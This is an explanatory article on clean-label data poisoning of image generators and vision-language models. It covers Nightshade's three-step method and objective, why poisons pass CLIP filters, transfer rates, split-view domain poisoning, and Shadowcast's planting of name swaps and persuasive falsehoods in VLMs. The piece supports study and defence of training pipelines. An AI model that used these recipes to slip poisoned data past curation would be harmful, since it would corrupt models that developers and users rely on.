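# Text-to-image poisons that pass CLIP similarity filters

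## What is a poisoned image-caption pair, and who makes one?

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E, produces an image from a written prompt. Developers train these models on huge numbers of captioned images, many of them copied from the open web, where anyone can post a picture with any caption. In data poisoning, someone exploits this by publishing images and captions designed to teach a model the wrong meaning of a word, so that a user who later asks for a dog, for example, gets a cat.

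Dataset builders often check image-caption pairs with CLIP, a model whose image encoder and text encoder place matching images and texts close together in one vector space. If the vectors for an image and its caption are too far apart, the builder drops the pair. This can catch a cat photo captioned "dog". It is harder to catch a dog photo, correctly captioned "dog", in which someone has changed the pixels slightly so that a model in training picks up the features of a cat. Nightshade, a free tool that computer scientists at the University of Chicago built for artists and released in early 2024, makes images like that.

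### How a model learns from captioned images

The best-known public collection is LAION, which has 5 billion images from 3 billion webpages, according to *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023). The captions are mostly "alt text", the short description that a web page's code attaches to an image. Curators remove pairs with very short captions and pairs whose text and image match badly, but they don't remove copyrighted work, so many artists have found their own pictures in the collection.

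Take one photo of a dog, $x$, with the caption $s$, "a photo of a dog". In a model like Stable Diffusion, an image encoder $\Phi$ compresses the photo into a much smaller block of numbers, $\Phi(x)$, which researchers call its features. A text encoder turns the caption into numbers as well. The training program then adds random noise to $\Phi(x)$, and a further network, the generator, has to estimate that noise from the noisy block and the caption. In symbols, training lowers

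$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, s)\rVert^2\right],$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ is $\Phi(x)$ after $t$ steps of noising, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the generator's estimate. Over many dog photos the caption becomes informative, because it narrows down what lies under the noise. When a user later types a prompt, the generator starts from pure noise and removes it bit by bit, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels.

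Shan's (2025) dissertation, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*, covers several of these tools and reduces the process to a simpler rule. Let $G(s)$ be the features that the model produces for the text $s$. Training adjusts $G$ until $G(s)$ matches the photo's features, $\Phi(x)$. This is a simplification, since no single photo is *the* match for the word "dog", but it is useful because it shows the weak point. The generator receives only $\Phi(x)$ and the caption, whereas a person who inspects the dataset looks at the photo $x$ itself.

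### Two ways to poison the word "dog"

A poisoner might want a model to generate images of cats when prompted for dogs. "Dog" is then the target concept, the word whose meaning the poison corrupts, and "cat" is the destination concept, what the model generates instead.

A simple way to make a poisoned pair is to caption an ordinary cat photo "a photo of a dog". This is a dirty-label poison, an unaltered image with a false caption. Training on such pairs pulls $G$("a photo of a dog") toward the features of a cat, and enough of them change what the model generates for "dog". *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tests this swap before developing a more sophisticated attack. Shawn Shan, the paper's lead author, told Keegan (2023), in *Meet Nightshade*, that such pairs are fairly easy to remove because people and many automated systems can tell that the caption is wrong.

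A clean-label poison keeps the caption true. The poisoner starts with a real photo $x$ of a dog and adds a perturbation $\delta$, a small change to the pixels. Software computes $\delta$ so that $\Phi(x+\delta)$ is close to the features of a cat picture, while limiting how visible the change is. A person still sees a dog, which matches the caption. But training pulls $G$("a photo of a dog") toward cat features, just as before, because the two poisons are nearly the same pair once the encoder has processed the image.

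A change too faint to notice can move the features that far. Researchers have known about this effect for over a decade, mostly from image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes perturbations that push an image into whatever class an attacker picks while people still recognise the original. One possible explanation it gives is that models rely on features that don't match human perception. These attacks target a finished model while it is in use. A clean-label poison applies the same kind of perturbation earlier, to the training data, so that the error becomes part of the model.

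How noticeable the changes are also depends on the viewer and the image. Artists can sometimes see the changes in their own pictures, according to Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI 'Poison' into Their Art. Here's How It Works*. The project page for Glaze, an older tool from the same laboratory, carries a warning that its changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds.

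### What the poisoner can and cannot do

In the Nightshade paper, Shan and colleagues set out a threat model, a list of what they assume an attacker can do. Their attacker can add a small number of image-caption pairs to the training data and choose both the images and the captions. The attacker also has a copy of an open text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, but no access to any other part of the trainer's pipeline. An ordinary internet user with a decent computer fits this description.

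The open model matters because the poisoner needs an encoder $\Phi$ to compute the perturbation, and a company may keep its own private. A perturbation built on a substitute model often works on the private one too, which NIST calls transferability. Several studies NIST cites found that different models have overlapping category boundaries, which would help explain why this works. How well it works depends partly on the substitute.

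The other assumption, that the poisoner can get pairs into the training data, is stronger than it seems. Posting an image is easy, but nobody outside the company can make a crawler collect it or a curator keep it, and the pair also has to pass the similarity filter. The assumption therefore requires that the poisoner can post pairs that survive curation, and whether a given poison does survive has to be tested.

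An attacker can also poison a dataset after it has been curated. Many web-scale datasets are lists of links to pictures on other people's websites. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written with American, British and New Zealand agencies, describes "split-view" poisoning, in which someone buys an expired domain on the list and changes what the links lead to. Gaining control of enough of a dataset costs roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for one named collection. The agencies recommend that curators publish a cryptographic hash of each file, so that a swapped file can be detected at download. Hashes don't protect against Nightshade, because its images are already poisoned when the curator first collects them.

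The poison's effect depends on how the developer trains the generator. A generator trained from scratch learns every word from the dataset, poison included. This takes a lot of computation: Shan gives a figure of more than 150,000 GPU hours for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Developers therefore often continue training an existing model on newly collected data. They made Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 this way, and SDXL 1.0 builds directly on SDXL 0.9. An existing model can already generate good images of a dog, and the poison has to undo that. But the new dataset is usually smaller, so each poisoned pair makes up a larger share of it. Shan and colleagues tested one model that they trained from scratch and three that they trained further.

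Continued training is also the only way Nightshade can affect an existing model. An artist cannot alter a copy that a company has already scraped. Shan confirmed to Keegan that the poison works only if someone treats an image and posts it, and a crawler then collects it.

### From protecting one artist to attacking the base model

The Chicago group did not start with poison for whole models. Artists approached it in 2022 about a narrower problem, style mimicry. A mimic downloads an open model and fine-tunes it, meaning that they train it a little further, on as few as 20 pieces by one artist. The model then produces any subject in that artist's style. Shan and colleagues, in the Glaze paper, measured an average of 18.3 minutes for this on a consumer graphics card. (Fine-tuning and continued training are mechanically much the same. The terms here separate a hobbyist with a folder of one person's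 paintings from a developer with a fresh crawl of the web.)

The same paper surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them working artists. More than 95% of the artists post their work online, and 53% of those had already cut back or taken work down, or expected to. Most participants objected to the scraping of art without permission or payment, as well as to AI art itself. The researchers recruited respondents through professional artists' networks while some of those artists were organising against AI companies, so the results are better evidence of why people want such tools than of what artists in general believe.

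Glaze, which the group first released in March 2023, is meant to protect artists from people who copy their style. It perturbs a picture so that its features resemble those of another style. In the example on the Glaze page, a realistic charcoal portrait looks to a model something like a Jackson Pollock. A mimic who fine-tunes a model on such pictures gets the wrong style when prompting it with the artist's name.

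*Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023), from a separate team, has a similar aim. It uses a single perturbation meant to hold up against several imitation methods. Liang and Wu tested it on Van Gogh paintings with textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for a style without changing the model's weights, and with DreamBooth, which retrains the weights. They measured precision, roughly the share of generated images that fall within the range of the originals. In Mist's default mode, precision dropped from 0.90 to 0.22 under textual inversion and from 0.88 to 0.10 under DreamBooth. Mist also spoiled the output of image-to-image tools, which rework an existing picture directly. None of these tests involved training a base model, the general-purpose model that others start from.

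Both tools depend on the fine-tuning set being small. The Nightshade paper describes the setting as 10 to 20 images by one artist, most of them protected. Protecting most of them may not be necessary. In the Glaze study, 87.2% of the artists surveyed still rated the protection successful when only a quarter of the artist's online work carried it. But no individual can protect a quarter of the images on the internet. According to the Glaze page, the tool does little or nothing for styles that base models have already learned, such as impressionism and Van Gogh's.

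Nightshade targets the base model. It attacks a concept, such as "dog" or "fantasy art", while Glaze protects a person's style. Nightshade relies on the combined effect of altered images from many contributors. If it works, it damages the results for everyone who prompts the model with that word, including people who have never tried to copy an artist. Engelbrecht (2025), in *The Great AI Art Heist*, describes the change as a move from defense to collective attack, which the researchers made once they saw that protecting individuals would not stop the scraping. Neither tool replaces the other, and Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator who spoke to Scientific American, runs each new piece through Nightshade and then Glaze before posting it.

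### Deterrent and hostile input

*New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024) quotes a statement in which the Nightshade researchers say they want to make unlicensed data costly enough that paying artists for a licence looks like a reasonable alternative, and that they do not aim to break models. Website owners can already use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but Shan notes that many crawlers ignore it, and that opting out leaves artists to find every copy of their own work. Poison works without the company's cooperation. Ben Zhao, who leads the project with Heather Zheng, said in the University of Chicago podcast episode *Fighting Back Against AI Piracy* that Nightshade gives "a little bit of teeth to copyright".

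Some supporters hope for more than that. The illustrator Eva Toorenent, quoted in The Week's *Nightshade*, expects AI companies to think twice because they risk destroying an entire model. Breen reports in *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models* that some critics liken the practice to illegal hacking.

Someone with no copyright grievance could follow the same published method. The Nightshade paper suggests that a carmaker could make prompts for "luxury cars" produce its own brand, or that a film studio could make prompts for its characters return generic ones. Keegan raised these commercial uses with Shan, who agreed that there could be misuse and collateral damage. Shan compared the situation to digital rights management, the copy-protection technology that companies have also abused, but thought the risk worth taking because artists otherwise have so little power.

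A security team can treat poisoned pairs the same way whoever made them, because it cannot tell from the pixels what the maker intended, and a model that produces cats for "dog" is equally broken whatever the intent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise organisations not to assume that web-scale datasets are clean, to verify data as far as possible before taking it in, and not to store anything suspicious. Developers have the same reason to follow this advice whether they paid for all of their images or none.

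Artists and security agencies could both accept a company detecting the altered images and leaving them out. Shan told Keegan that if this happens, "in some sense, we also win", because the company has dropped work that the artists did not want it to use. But the company can only leave out images it recognises as altered, and a clean-label poison is designed to look like an ordinary picture, for example of a dog.

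## How does a CLIP similarity filter decide which pairs to keep?

A similarity filter computes a CLIP score for each image-caption pair and drops the pair if the score is below a threshold. LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset of the same name, published its procedure in detail, and later dataset builders copied much of it.

### From web page to score

LAION's data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a new snapshot of the web about once a month. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe how their software searched the code of archived pages for image tags with alt-text, then sorted the texts into English, other languages, and texts whose language it could not detect. Roughly 300 small cloud machines downloaded the images. The researchers removed captions under five characters, image files under 5 KB and redundant images before running the remaining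 pairs through CLIP.

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs. Each training step takes a batch of pairs and adjusts the two encoders to bring each image's vector closer to its own caption's vector than to those of the other captions in the batch. Photos of dogs end up near the word "dog" because the word helps distinguish them from the rest of the batch. LAION used ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, because OpenAI had not yet released the larger ones when the work began. For captions in languages other than English, it used a multilingual version.

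Write $f$ for CLIP's image encoder and $g$ for its text encoder. (In a model like Stable Diffusion, $f$ is a separate network from $\Phi$, the encoder whose features the generator learns from.) The CLIP score of an image $x$ and a caption $s$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\text{score}(x, s) = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(s)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert \, \lVert g(s)\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so only their direction affects the score. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

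Suppose the image is a photo of a dog on a beach, and CLIP's vectors have three entries instead of several hundred. All the numbers here are invented. Let $f(x) = (2, 1, 2)$, which has length 3. The three caption vectors below each have length 7, so the denominator is always 21.

| Caption | Caption vector | Top of fraction | Score | Threshold of 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog running on a beach" | (3, 6, −2) | 8 | 0.38 | keep |
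| "a cat on a sofa" | (6, −3, −2) | 5 | 0.24 | drop |
| "IMG_2187.jpg" | (2, −6, 3) | 4 | 0.19 | drop |

The filter is meant to remove useless captions like the file name. The cat caption is a dirty-label poison, and the filter drops it for the same reason, a low similarity score, without testing for malice. A clean-label poison would have the caption in the first row.

### Where the thresholds come from

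Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) set the similarity threshold for *LAION-400M*, LAION's first large collection, at 0.3 after people had looked at samples. For LAION-5B, the team lowered it to 0.28 for English pairs and 0.26 for all others. They started from about 50 billion images and kept 5.85 billion pairs, or about 12%.

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, chose their threshold by experiment. They collected 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl, trained CLIP-type models on different selections from this pool, and tested each model on 38 image classification and retrieval tasks. Keeping roughly the top 30% of pairs by CLIP score worked best. Looser cuts let in more noise, and stricter ones left too little variety. Their paper lists the threshold that corresponds to each share of the pool, for ViT-B/32 and for the larger ViT-L/14:

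| Share of pool kept | ViT-B/32 threshold | ViT-L/14 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.295 |
| 20% | 0.300 | 0.266 |
| 30% | 0.281 | 0.243 |
| 50% | 0.247 | 0.203 |
| 90% | 0.193 | 0.129 |

A similarity threshold can only be interpreted if the model is named, since 0.243 on the larger CLIP is as strict as 0.281 on the smaller one. Scores are also close together. On ViT-B/32, the middle 80% of the pool lies between 0.193 and 0.325, so an increase of a few hundredths is enough to move a pair past a large part of the pool.

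LAION-5B's English threshold is almost identical to DataComp's for the same model, yet LAION kept 12% and DataComp kept 30%. Much of the gap probably comes from how each team counted its starting pool. DataComp counted only the pairs left after downloading, filtering out explicit content and removing images too similar to its test sets. Fewer than half of its attempted downloads produced a usable pair. LAION's starting count of 50 billion seems to cover all images listed in Common Crawl, including dead links. If so, 12% is the share that passed the whole pipeline, and the similarity filter kept a larger share of the pairs it tested.

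Filtering by CLIP score improved accuracy in DataComp's largest experiment. A model trained on the unfiltered pool classified 72.3% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, while one trained on the top 30% by CLIP score reached 76.4%. Adding a second filter, which keeps only images that resemble ImageNet's own, raised accuracy to 79.2% and produced the released dataset, DataComp-1B. These results don't show how well an image generator trained on the filtered data would draw or withstand deliberate attempts to mislead it, because they only measure image recognition.

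### What a high score leaves out

The filter is useful because many images on the web have missing or uninformative captions. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular home pages in which 22.1% of images had no alt-text. Of the images with alt-text, 10.9% had text that described nothing, such as the word "blank". Site owners also write alt-text for search engines rather than for people. CLIP is good at filtering out careless captions like these. *T-MARS* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports sorting 500 pairs from LAION by hand and finding only 3.7% in which the image and caption were unrelated.

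In about 40% of the same 500 pairs, the image contained written words that matched the caption, and in 20.7% those words were the only thing that matched. Many of these images were book covers. CLIP can recognize written words to some extent, so a picture of a title can score well against a caption that repeats the title, whatever else is in the picture. The score is a single number for the whole image, so it doesn't show which part of the image produced it.

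Maini and colleagues' remedy, T-MARS, finds the written words in each image, paints over them with the average colour of the surrounding pixels, and computes the CLIP score again. It then drops the half of the dataset with the lowest new scores, but training still uses the original images. On a sample of 64 million LAION pairs, this raised one model's ImageNet accuracy from 26.3% to 32.5%. Raising the CLIP threshold until half of the pairs were gone lowered accuracy slightly, to 25.7%. A stricter CLIP filter is therefore not always better, because it selects more strongly for whatever raises the CLIP score.

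CLIP filtering also affects which groups of people are represented in the data. Hong and colleagues ran DataComp's ViT-L/14 filter on 12.8 million pairs and compared the share of each group that passed. The filter was set to keep 30% of pairs overall. Pairs whose text their software identified as English passed 48% of the time, and pairs in Western European languages generally passed more often than those in other languages. Captions that mentioned lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than captions with other identity words. Among images with a single detected face, those that Amazon's face-analysis software labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42% before filtering and by 64% after.

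These groups are guesses made by software or from keywords, as the study acknowledges. The dataset ends up skewed, but the study does not show that CLIP penalises a group as such, since some groups' pictures may come from websites with worse alt-text.

Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category, about 20 percentage points above the next. Blogs and other sites where users post their own material were common in the pool but did not have notably high pass rates. The filter keeps professionally captioned pictures more often, and many of these are for sale. Whether a poisoned image gets through depends partly on how well its caption is written. An artist's drawing with a vague caption could easily fail, whether or not it is poisoned.

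CLIP was not meant for filtering datasets. Hong and colleagues point out that OpenAI's documentation puts any deployed use of the model out of scope, and they argue strongly against building future datasets with it. Schuhmann and colleagues concede in the LAION-5B paper that a dataset curated with CLIP inherits its flaws and biases. They expected the small version of CLIP they used to keep some weak pairs and discard some good ones.

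Those errors occur when the filter is used against noise, such as careless captions, which does not adapt to the filter. A poisoner can adapt, because OpenAI released CLIP publicly and LAION published its thresholds, so anyone who makes a pair can compute its score and check it against the threshold. DataComp addresses poisoning by publishing a hash of every image, but this only protects against files swapped after collection. Measuring how many poisons the similarity test itself stops requires experiments.

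### What current pipelines use

LAION withdrew LAION-5B after researchers found links to suspected child abuse images in it, and in August 2024 released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. Datasets derived from LAION-5B still reflect the original CLIP filtering. For *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*, Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025) took 19 million English pairs from Re-LAION-5B and replaced every caption with one written by a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text as input and writes text. The images are still ones whose original alt-text passed the 0.28 test.

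Developers of new text-to-image models also use CLIP-type filters, mainly where they still train on captions from the web. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes three groups of training data: images with their web captions, images with captions by a VLM, and images with a mixture of both. The developers removed mismatched pairs from the web-caption group with two filters, one built on Chinese CLIP and the other on SigLIP 2, a newer relative of CLIP. They kept web captions because these contain names, such as those of plants or cartoon characters, that a VLM often fails to supply. *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) reports dropping every pair that scored below 0.20 on a multilingual CLIP. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) also reports a text-image alignment check, one of a set of filters that become stricter as training moves to higher resolutions.

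Datasets for training CLIP-type models also still use this method. *DanQing* (2026), a Chinese dataset built from recent Common Crawl data, follows LAION-400M but sets an upper limit as well as a lower one. It keeps pairs whose image and caption vectors are a distance $d$ of 1.06 to 1.24 apart. For vectors of length 1, the cosine equals $1 - d^2/2$, so this range corresponds to CLIP scores between about 0.23 and 0.44. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) uses the score as a first pass, keeping the top 70% of pairs by CLIP similarity and then ranking those by how much the match depends on individual phrases in the caption. *TuringViT* (2026) generates several captions per image and favors those that fit their own image better than they fit others.

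When a VLM writes the captions, there is no careless alt-text to filter out, so pipelines use similarity scores for other purposes. *BlendFusion* (2026), a pipeline for computer-rendered training images, offers a CLIP threshold as an optional check on the VLM's captions. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) uses SigLIP 2 to compare each image with stock phrases such as "an image with a watermark" to find images to discard, then captions the rest with a VLM.

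Increasingly, a VLM also judges the pairs. *Trust the Model* (Toibazar, Al-Badawi and colleagues, 2025) trained a small VLM to rate pairs from 1 to 10 and give reasons, then compared its ratings with CLIP scores on 4,994 web pairs. The average CLIP score was 0.27 for pairs rated 1 to 3 and 0.32 for pairs rated 9 or 10. CLIP scores were therefore higher for the pairs the VLM rated best, but only by 0.05 on average. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset for fine-tuning image generators, reports that automatic scores of the kind used to predict human preference missed fine-grained mismatches. The project switched to a VLM that reasons before it answers, which requires much more computation. Together with a filter for visual appeal, this VLM removed about 70% of the pairs.

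The most recent text-to-image reports also use VLMs to check whether images and text match. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) used a VLM to rate how well each image followed its text, from 0 to 100, and discarded everything below 60. In two large photograph collections, that rule alone removed about a fifth of the images. In *LLaDA-Image*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had VLMs write each caption from the image alone, then had one of the VLMs compare each caption with its image and reject bad matches. More than 90% of their training samples had no caption, so a similarity filter would have had no text to compare with the image.

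Published reports like these show what is possible and common among open developers. They are weaker evidence about commercial systems, whose data recipes remain largely inaccessible, as Chen and colleagues note. Open developers still use CLIP-type scores wherever they use web captions, and VLM judges now do much of the checking of captions and prompts written by other models.

A VLM judge processes more detail than CLIP, but its developers use it for much the same check. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one such judge, a Gemini model that screened training examples. Its task was to check whether the image faithfully depicts the prompt, because mismatched pairs would teach a model wrong associations. An indoor scene for a "beachside" prompt counts as a mismatch, but blur and compression artefacts do not, because the instructions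 treat them as image quality issues. Under these instructions, if the judge recognises the dog in a perturbed photo of a dog, it should answer that the pair matches.

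## How can an image match its caption and still teach the wrong thing?

A similarity filter and a text-to-image model use different image encoders, so a perturbation can change a photo's encoding in one much more than in the other. Nightshade's perturbation moves a dog photo toward a cat in the text-to-image model's encoder, $\Phi$, but barely moves it in CLIP's image encoder, $f$, where it stays close to the word "dog".

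### Where false captions fall short

Shan and colleagues started with the dirty-label attack, which puts false captions on unaltered pictures. They tried it on 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 art styles), choosing an unrelated destination concept for each. The attack worked with enough mislabeled pairs, and it worked better on styles than on objects, probably because a style fills the whole picture and an object fills only part of it.

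When the researchers tried a similarity filter, it caught most of the attack's image-caption pairs. The attack also needs hundreds of pairs to corrupt a concept. Much of what a poisoner posts may never reach a training set, so each pair that does needs to have a larger effect.

Glaze already produces images whose features don't match their appearance, so Shan and colleagues adapted it to attack whole concepts. Success still took about 800 samples, roughly as many as with false captions. Perturbing the images could hide the mismatch, but it did not make the poison much stronger. In Nightshade, the poisoner therefore chooses captions and destination images that strengthen the poison before perturbing anything.

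### The three steps of Nightshade

The poisoner starts with a large pool of ordinary captioned dog photos and uses an open model's text encoder to measure how close each caption is to the word "dog". A caption like "a brown dog sitting" would probably rank higher than "our picnic, with kites, cousins and the dog", which is about several things at once. The poisoner keeps the few thousand closest captions and draws from them at random, which makes it harder for a defender to reproduce the selection.

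In the second step, the poisoner prompts the open model with "a photo of a cat" once for each poison. Shan and colleagues call the resulting pictures of the destination concept anchor images. Real cat photos would differ in pose, background and lighting, and some would show only part of the cat. A bare prompt produces something close to the model's typical cat, which is what the poisoner wants the poisoned model to draw in place of a dog.

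Pairing the anchors with the chosen captions would already make a strong poison, but a dirty-label one. So the poisoner goes back to the natural dog photo that came with each caption, and perturbs that photo until its features approach an anchor's. Software computes the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lVert \Phi(x_t+\delta) - \Phi(x^a)\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\cdot\max\left(\lVert\delta\rVert_{\text{LPIPS}} - p,\ 0\right)$$

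Here $t$ is the caption, $x_t$ is the natural photo that came with it, and $x^a$ is the anchor. $\Phi$ is the open model's image encoder, which the paper writes as $F$. The first term is the squared distance between the features of the altered dog photo and those of the cat.

The second term penalizes visible change. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, using features from a neural network. The poisoner sets $p$, the most change they will accept, and $\alpha$, the weight of the penalty. As long as the change stays under $p$, the second term is zero and only the distance to the cat counts. Beyond $p$, further visible change is worthwhile only if it reduces that distance by more than it adds to the penalty. The dog's features therefore get near the cat's but don't necessarily reach them. Each image took about a minute and a half on one graphics card.

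The technique of perturbing a photo to match another picture's features predates Nightshade. *IMPRESS* (2023) explains that PhotoGuard, a tool that protects photos from AI editing, can alter a photo until the encoder's output resembles its output for a plain grey image or random noise. Nightshade instead uses a picture of a cat as the target, which gives the generator something specific to learn.

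### Why the poisons add up

During training, each image-caption pair contributes a small update to the model's weights. Clean dog photos vary in breed, angle and setting, some show the dog only in a corner, and some captions mention it only in passing. Their updates partly conflict, so the model learns the word "dog" slowly. The poisons share a narrow set of captions, and each targets a typical example of the same destination concept, so their updates mostly push the weights in the same direction.

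As a rough illustration, a hundred updates of size 1 add up to 100 if they all point the same way, but only to about 10, the square root of their number, if they point in unrelated directions, because most of the movement cancels out. Updates from clean dog photos add up to more than that because the photos all show dogs, but the differences between the photos still slow the learning. The poisons differ from one another much less, so a small number of them can outweigh a larger number of clean photos.

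The disappointing result with Glaze fits this explanation. Glaze normally makes each target by redrawing the artist's own image in another style, so the targets vary about as much as the originals. But Nightshade differs from Glaze in several ways, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of the captions from that of the anchors.

Shan and colleagues also looked for the changed association inside a poisoned model. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 further on data that included 200 poisons, then mapped its cross-attention layers, which link prompt words to regions of the image. The map for "hat" highlighted the shape of a hat in the clean model but a banana, the destination concept, in the poisoned one.

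### One dog photo in two encoders

We can use the photo of a dog on a beach again, with the caption "a dog running on a beach". In this example, $\Phi$ produces two numbers for each image instead of thousands, CLIP's vectors have three entries, as before, and all the values are invented.

| Image paired with the dog caption | Features in $\Phi$ | Distance from cat anchor | CLIP vector | CLIP score |
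|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog photo | (1, 8) | 10 | (2, 1, 2) | 0.38 |
| Poisoned dog photo | (8, 3) | 1.4 | (2.1, 0.9, 2) | 0.36 |
| Cat anchor | (9, 2) | 0 | (2, −1, −2) | 0.19 |

With a threshold of 0.28, the filter drops the cat and keeps both dogs. Training then uses only the features in $\Phi$ and the caption, so the poisoned photo pairs features very close to a cat's with the words "a dog running on a beach".

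In the researchers' own test, an alignment filter flagged just under half of the Nightshade samples while wrongly flagging 10% of clean image-caption pairs, so the poisons' scores do differ somewhat from those of clean pairs.

Shan and colleagues offer what they call a likely explanation for why a change that is large in $\Phi$ can be small in $f$. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions, and a caption might mention a dog and a beach but hardly ever the exact texture of the fur, so CLIP's vectors probably depend mostly on high-level content. Developers train an encoder like $\Phi$ so that a decoder can rebuild the picture from its output, which requires fine detail. A perturbation made of fine detail could therefore change $\Phi$ a lot and $f$ hardly at all.

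This hypothesis is reasonable, but there is a simpler one. The poisoner computes $\delta$ on $\Phi$, not $f$, and a perturbation often has less effect on a network it was not made for. CLIP is not immune to perturbations in general. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao et al., 2025) describes an attack on a later stage of training, in which developers adjust a text-to-image model to human preferences. Many of the reward models that score images at this stage contain a frozen copy of CLIP or of BLIP, a similar model. With access to that encoder, the researchers could make a harmless-looking image whose encoded features resembled those of a different concept. CLIP's weak response to Nightshade may therefore be due as much to how the poisoner computed the perturbation as to what CLIP learned.

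Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, examined the features of Glaze and Nightshade images in another network, one that detects and removes such perturbations. The images still grouped by what they depicted, and the protection appeared as a smaller pattern within each group. They describe this as a deformation of features rather than a change of meaning. This fits the idea that a poisoned dog image resembles a cat mainly in encoders like the poisoner's, though they did not measure how far the images had moved in $\Phi$.

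### How much depends on the image encoder

Several studies of related tools also point to $\Phi$ as the weak component. Most of these studies concern protection against fine-tuning a model on a few pictures of one person or by one artist. *CAT* (2025) compared the features of clean and protected photos and found distortion with every protection method it covered. *Pixel is a Barrier* (Xue and Chen, 2024) cites measurements in which features changed up to ten times as much as pixels.

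*Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization* (2026) passes images through the encoder and decoder, then uses CLIP to compare each output with its input. The similarity was 0.976 without protection and 0.874 with it. These scores compare two images rather than an image and its caption, but they suggest that CLIP can detect some of the damage once the encoder and decoder have turned it back into a picture.

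*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports small-scale experiments on DreamBooth, the fine-tuning method on which Liang and Wu tested Mist. The attack became much less effective when it perturbed the features directly and so could no longer exploit the encoder's sensitivity.

### Poisoning a model the attacker does not have

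To measure how well poisons work when made on a substitute model, Shan and colleagues made poisons on each of four models and tested them on all four, using 200 poisons each time. They trained one model, LD-CC, from scratch on a million captioned images, and further trained the other three, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of images generated for the target concept that a CLIP-based classifier assigned to another concept.

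| Model used to make the poison | LD-CC | Stable Diffusion 2 | SDXL | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LD-CC | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
| SDXL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

The columns show the model that trained on the poison. Success rates range from 72% to 96% overall, and from 72% to 90% when the attacker and the trainer used different models. SDXL was the best substitute for the trainer's model, with at least 85% success on each of the others. Shan and colleagues suspect that a stronger model extracts more widely shared features.

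The DeepFloyd results are harder to explain. DeepFloyd works directly on pixels, whereas Stable Diffusion compresses the picture first. Xue and Chen tested both kinds of model by adding perturbations to photos and asking each model to edit them. They scored the edits with FID, which measures how far one set of images is from another, so a large increase means that the perturbation ruined the edits. At a medium strength, FID rose from 45 to 179 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. For DeepFloyd's second stage it went from 85 to 82, which means no damage, even though they had computed the perturbations on the pixel models themselves. They attribute this to how a pixel model is trained. It sees noisy pixels at every level of noise, so a little extra noise doesn't disrupt it.

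That is hard to reconcile with success rates of 79% to 90% on DeepFloyd. DeepFloyd trains on pixels, so it would receive a picture that still looks like a dog, with a caption about a dog. The objective also requires $\Phi$, and it isn't obvious what $\Phi$ would be in such a model. The two findings don't contradict each other outright, because Xue and Chen did not test Nightshade, and editing one photo is a different task from training on hundreds. But the encoder explanation accounts for the DeepFloyd figures less well than for the rest, and an independent replication on a pixel model would be valuable.

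### Shadowcast: a true caption on the wrong features

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao et al., 2024) attacks vision-language models. One test aimed to make a model identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden. The attacker starts with a photo of Biden and perturbs it until its features in the model's vision encoder approach those of a Trump photo. The accompanying text describes Biden, so a person who checks the pair finds nothing wrong. Training links Trump-like features to the name "Biden", and the model later gives that name when a user shows it a real photo of Trump.

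Like Nightshade, Shadowcast alters an image to bring its features close to those of another concept, while limiting the visible change. A Nightshade image shows the concept under attack but has features close to the destination concept's. Shadowcast reverses these roles because a VLM turns images into text, so its images show the destination concept and have features close to those of the concept under attack.

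The attacker also has to prepare the text. Xu and colleagues had a VLM describe each photo and a language model rewrite the description to stress the destination concept. This let them go beyond swapping names to what they call a persuasion attack, where the destination is an argument, such as that a plate of junk food is nutritious. Human raters found the poisoned models' answers still coherent.

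Xu and colleagues mixed the poisons into a fine-tuning set of 3,500 image descriptions. With 30 poisons, both label-swapping attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time. With 50, or about 1.4% of the data, they succeeded more than 95% of the time for Trump and Biden and more than 80% for a car's "check engine" light, which the poisons were meant to make the model read as a low-fuel warning. One of the persuasion tests is weaker evidence, because the clean model already described video games as good for physical health in about half of the test images.

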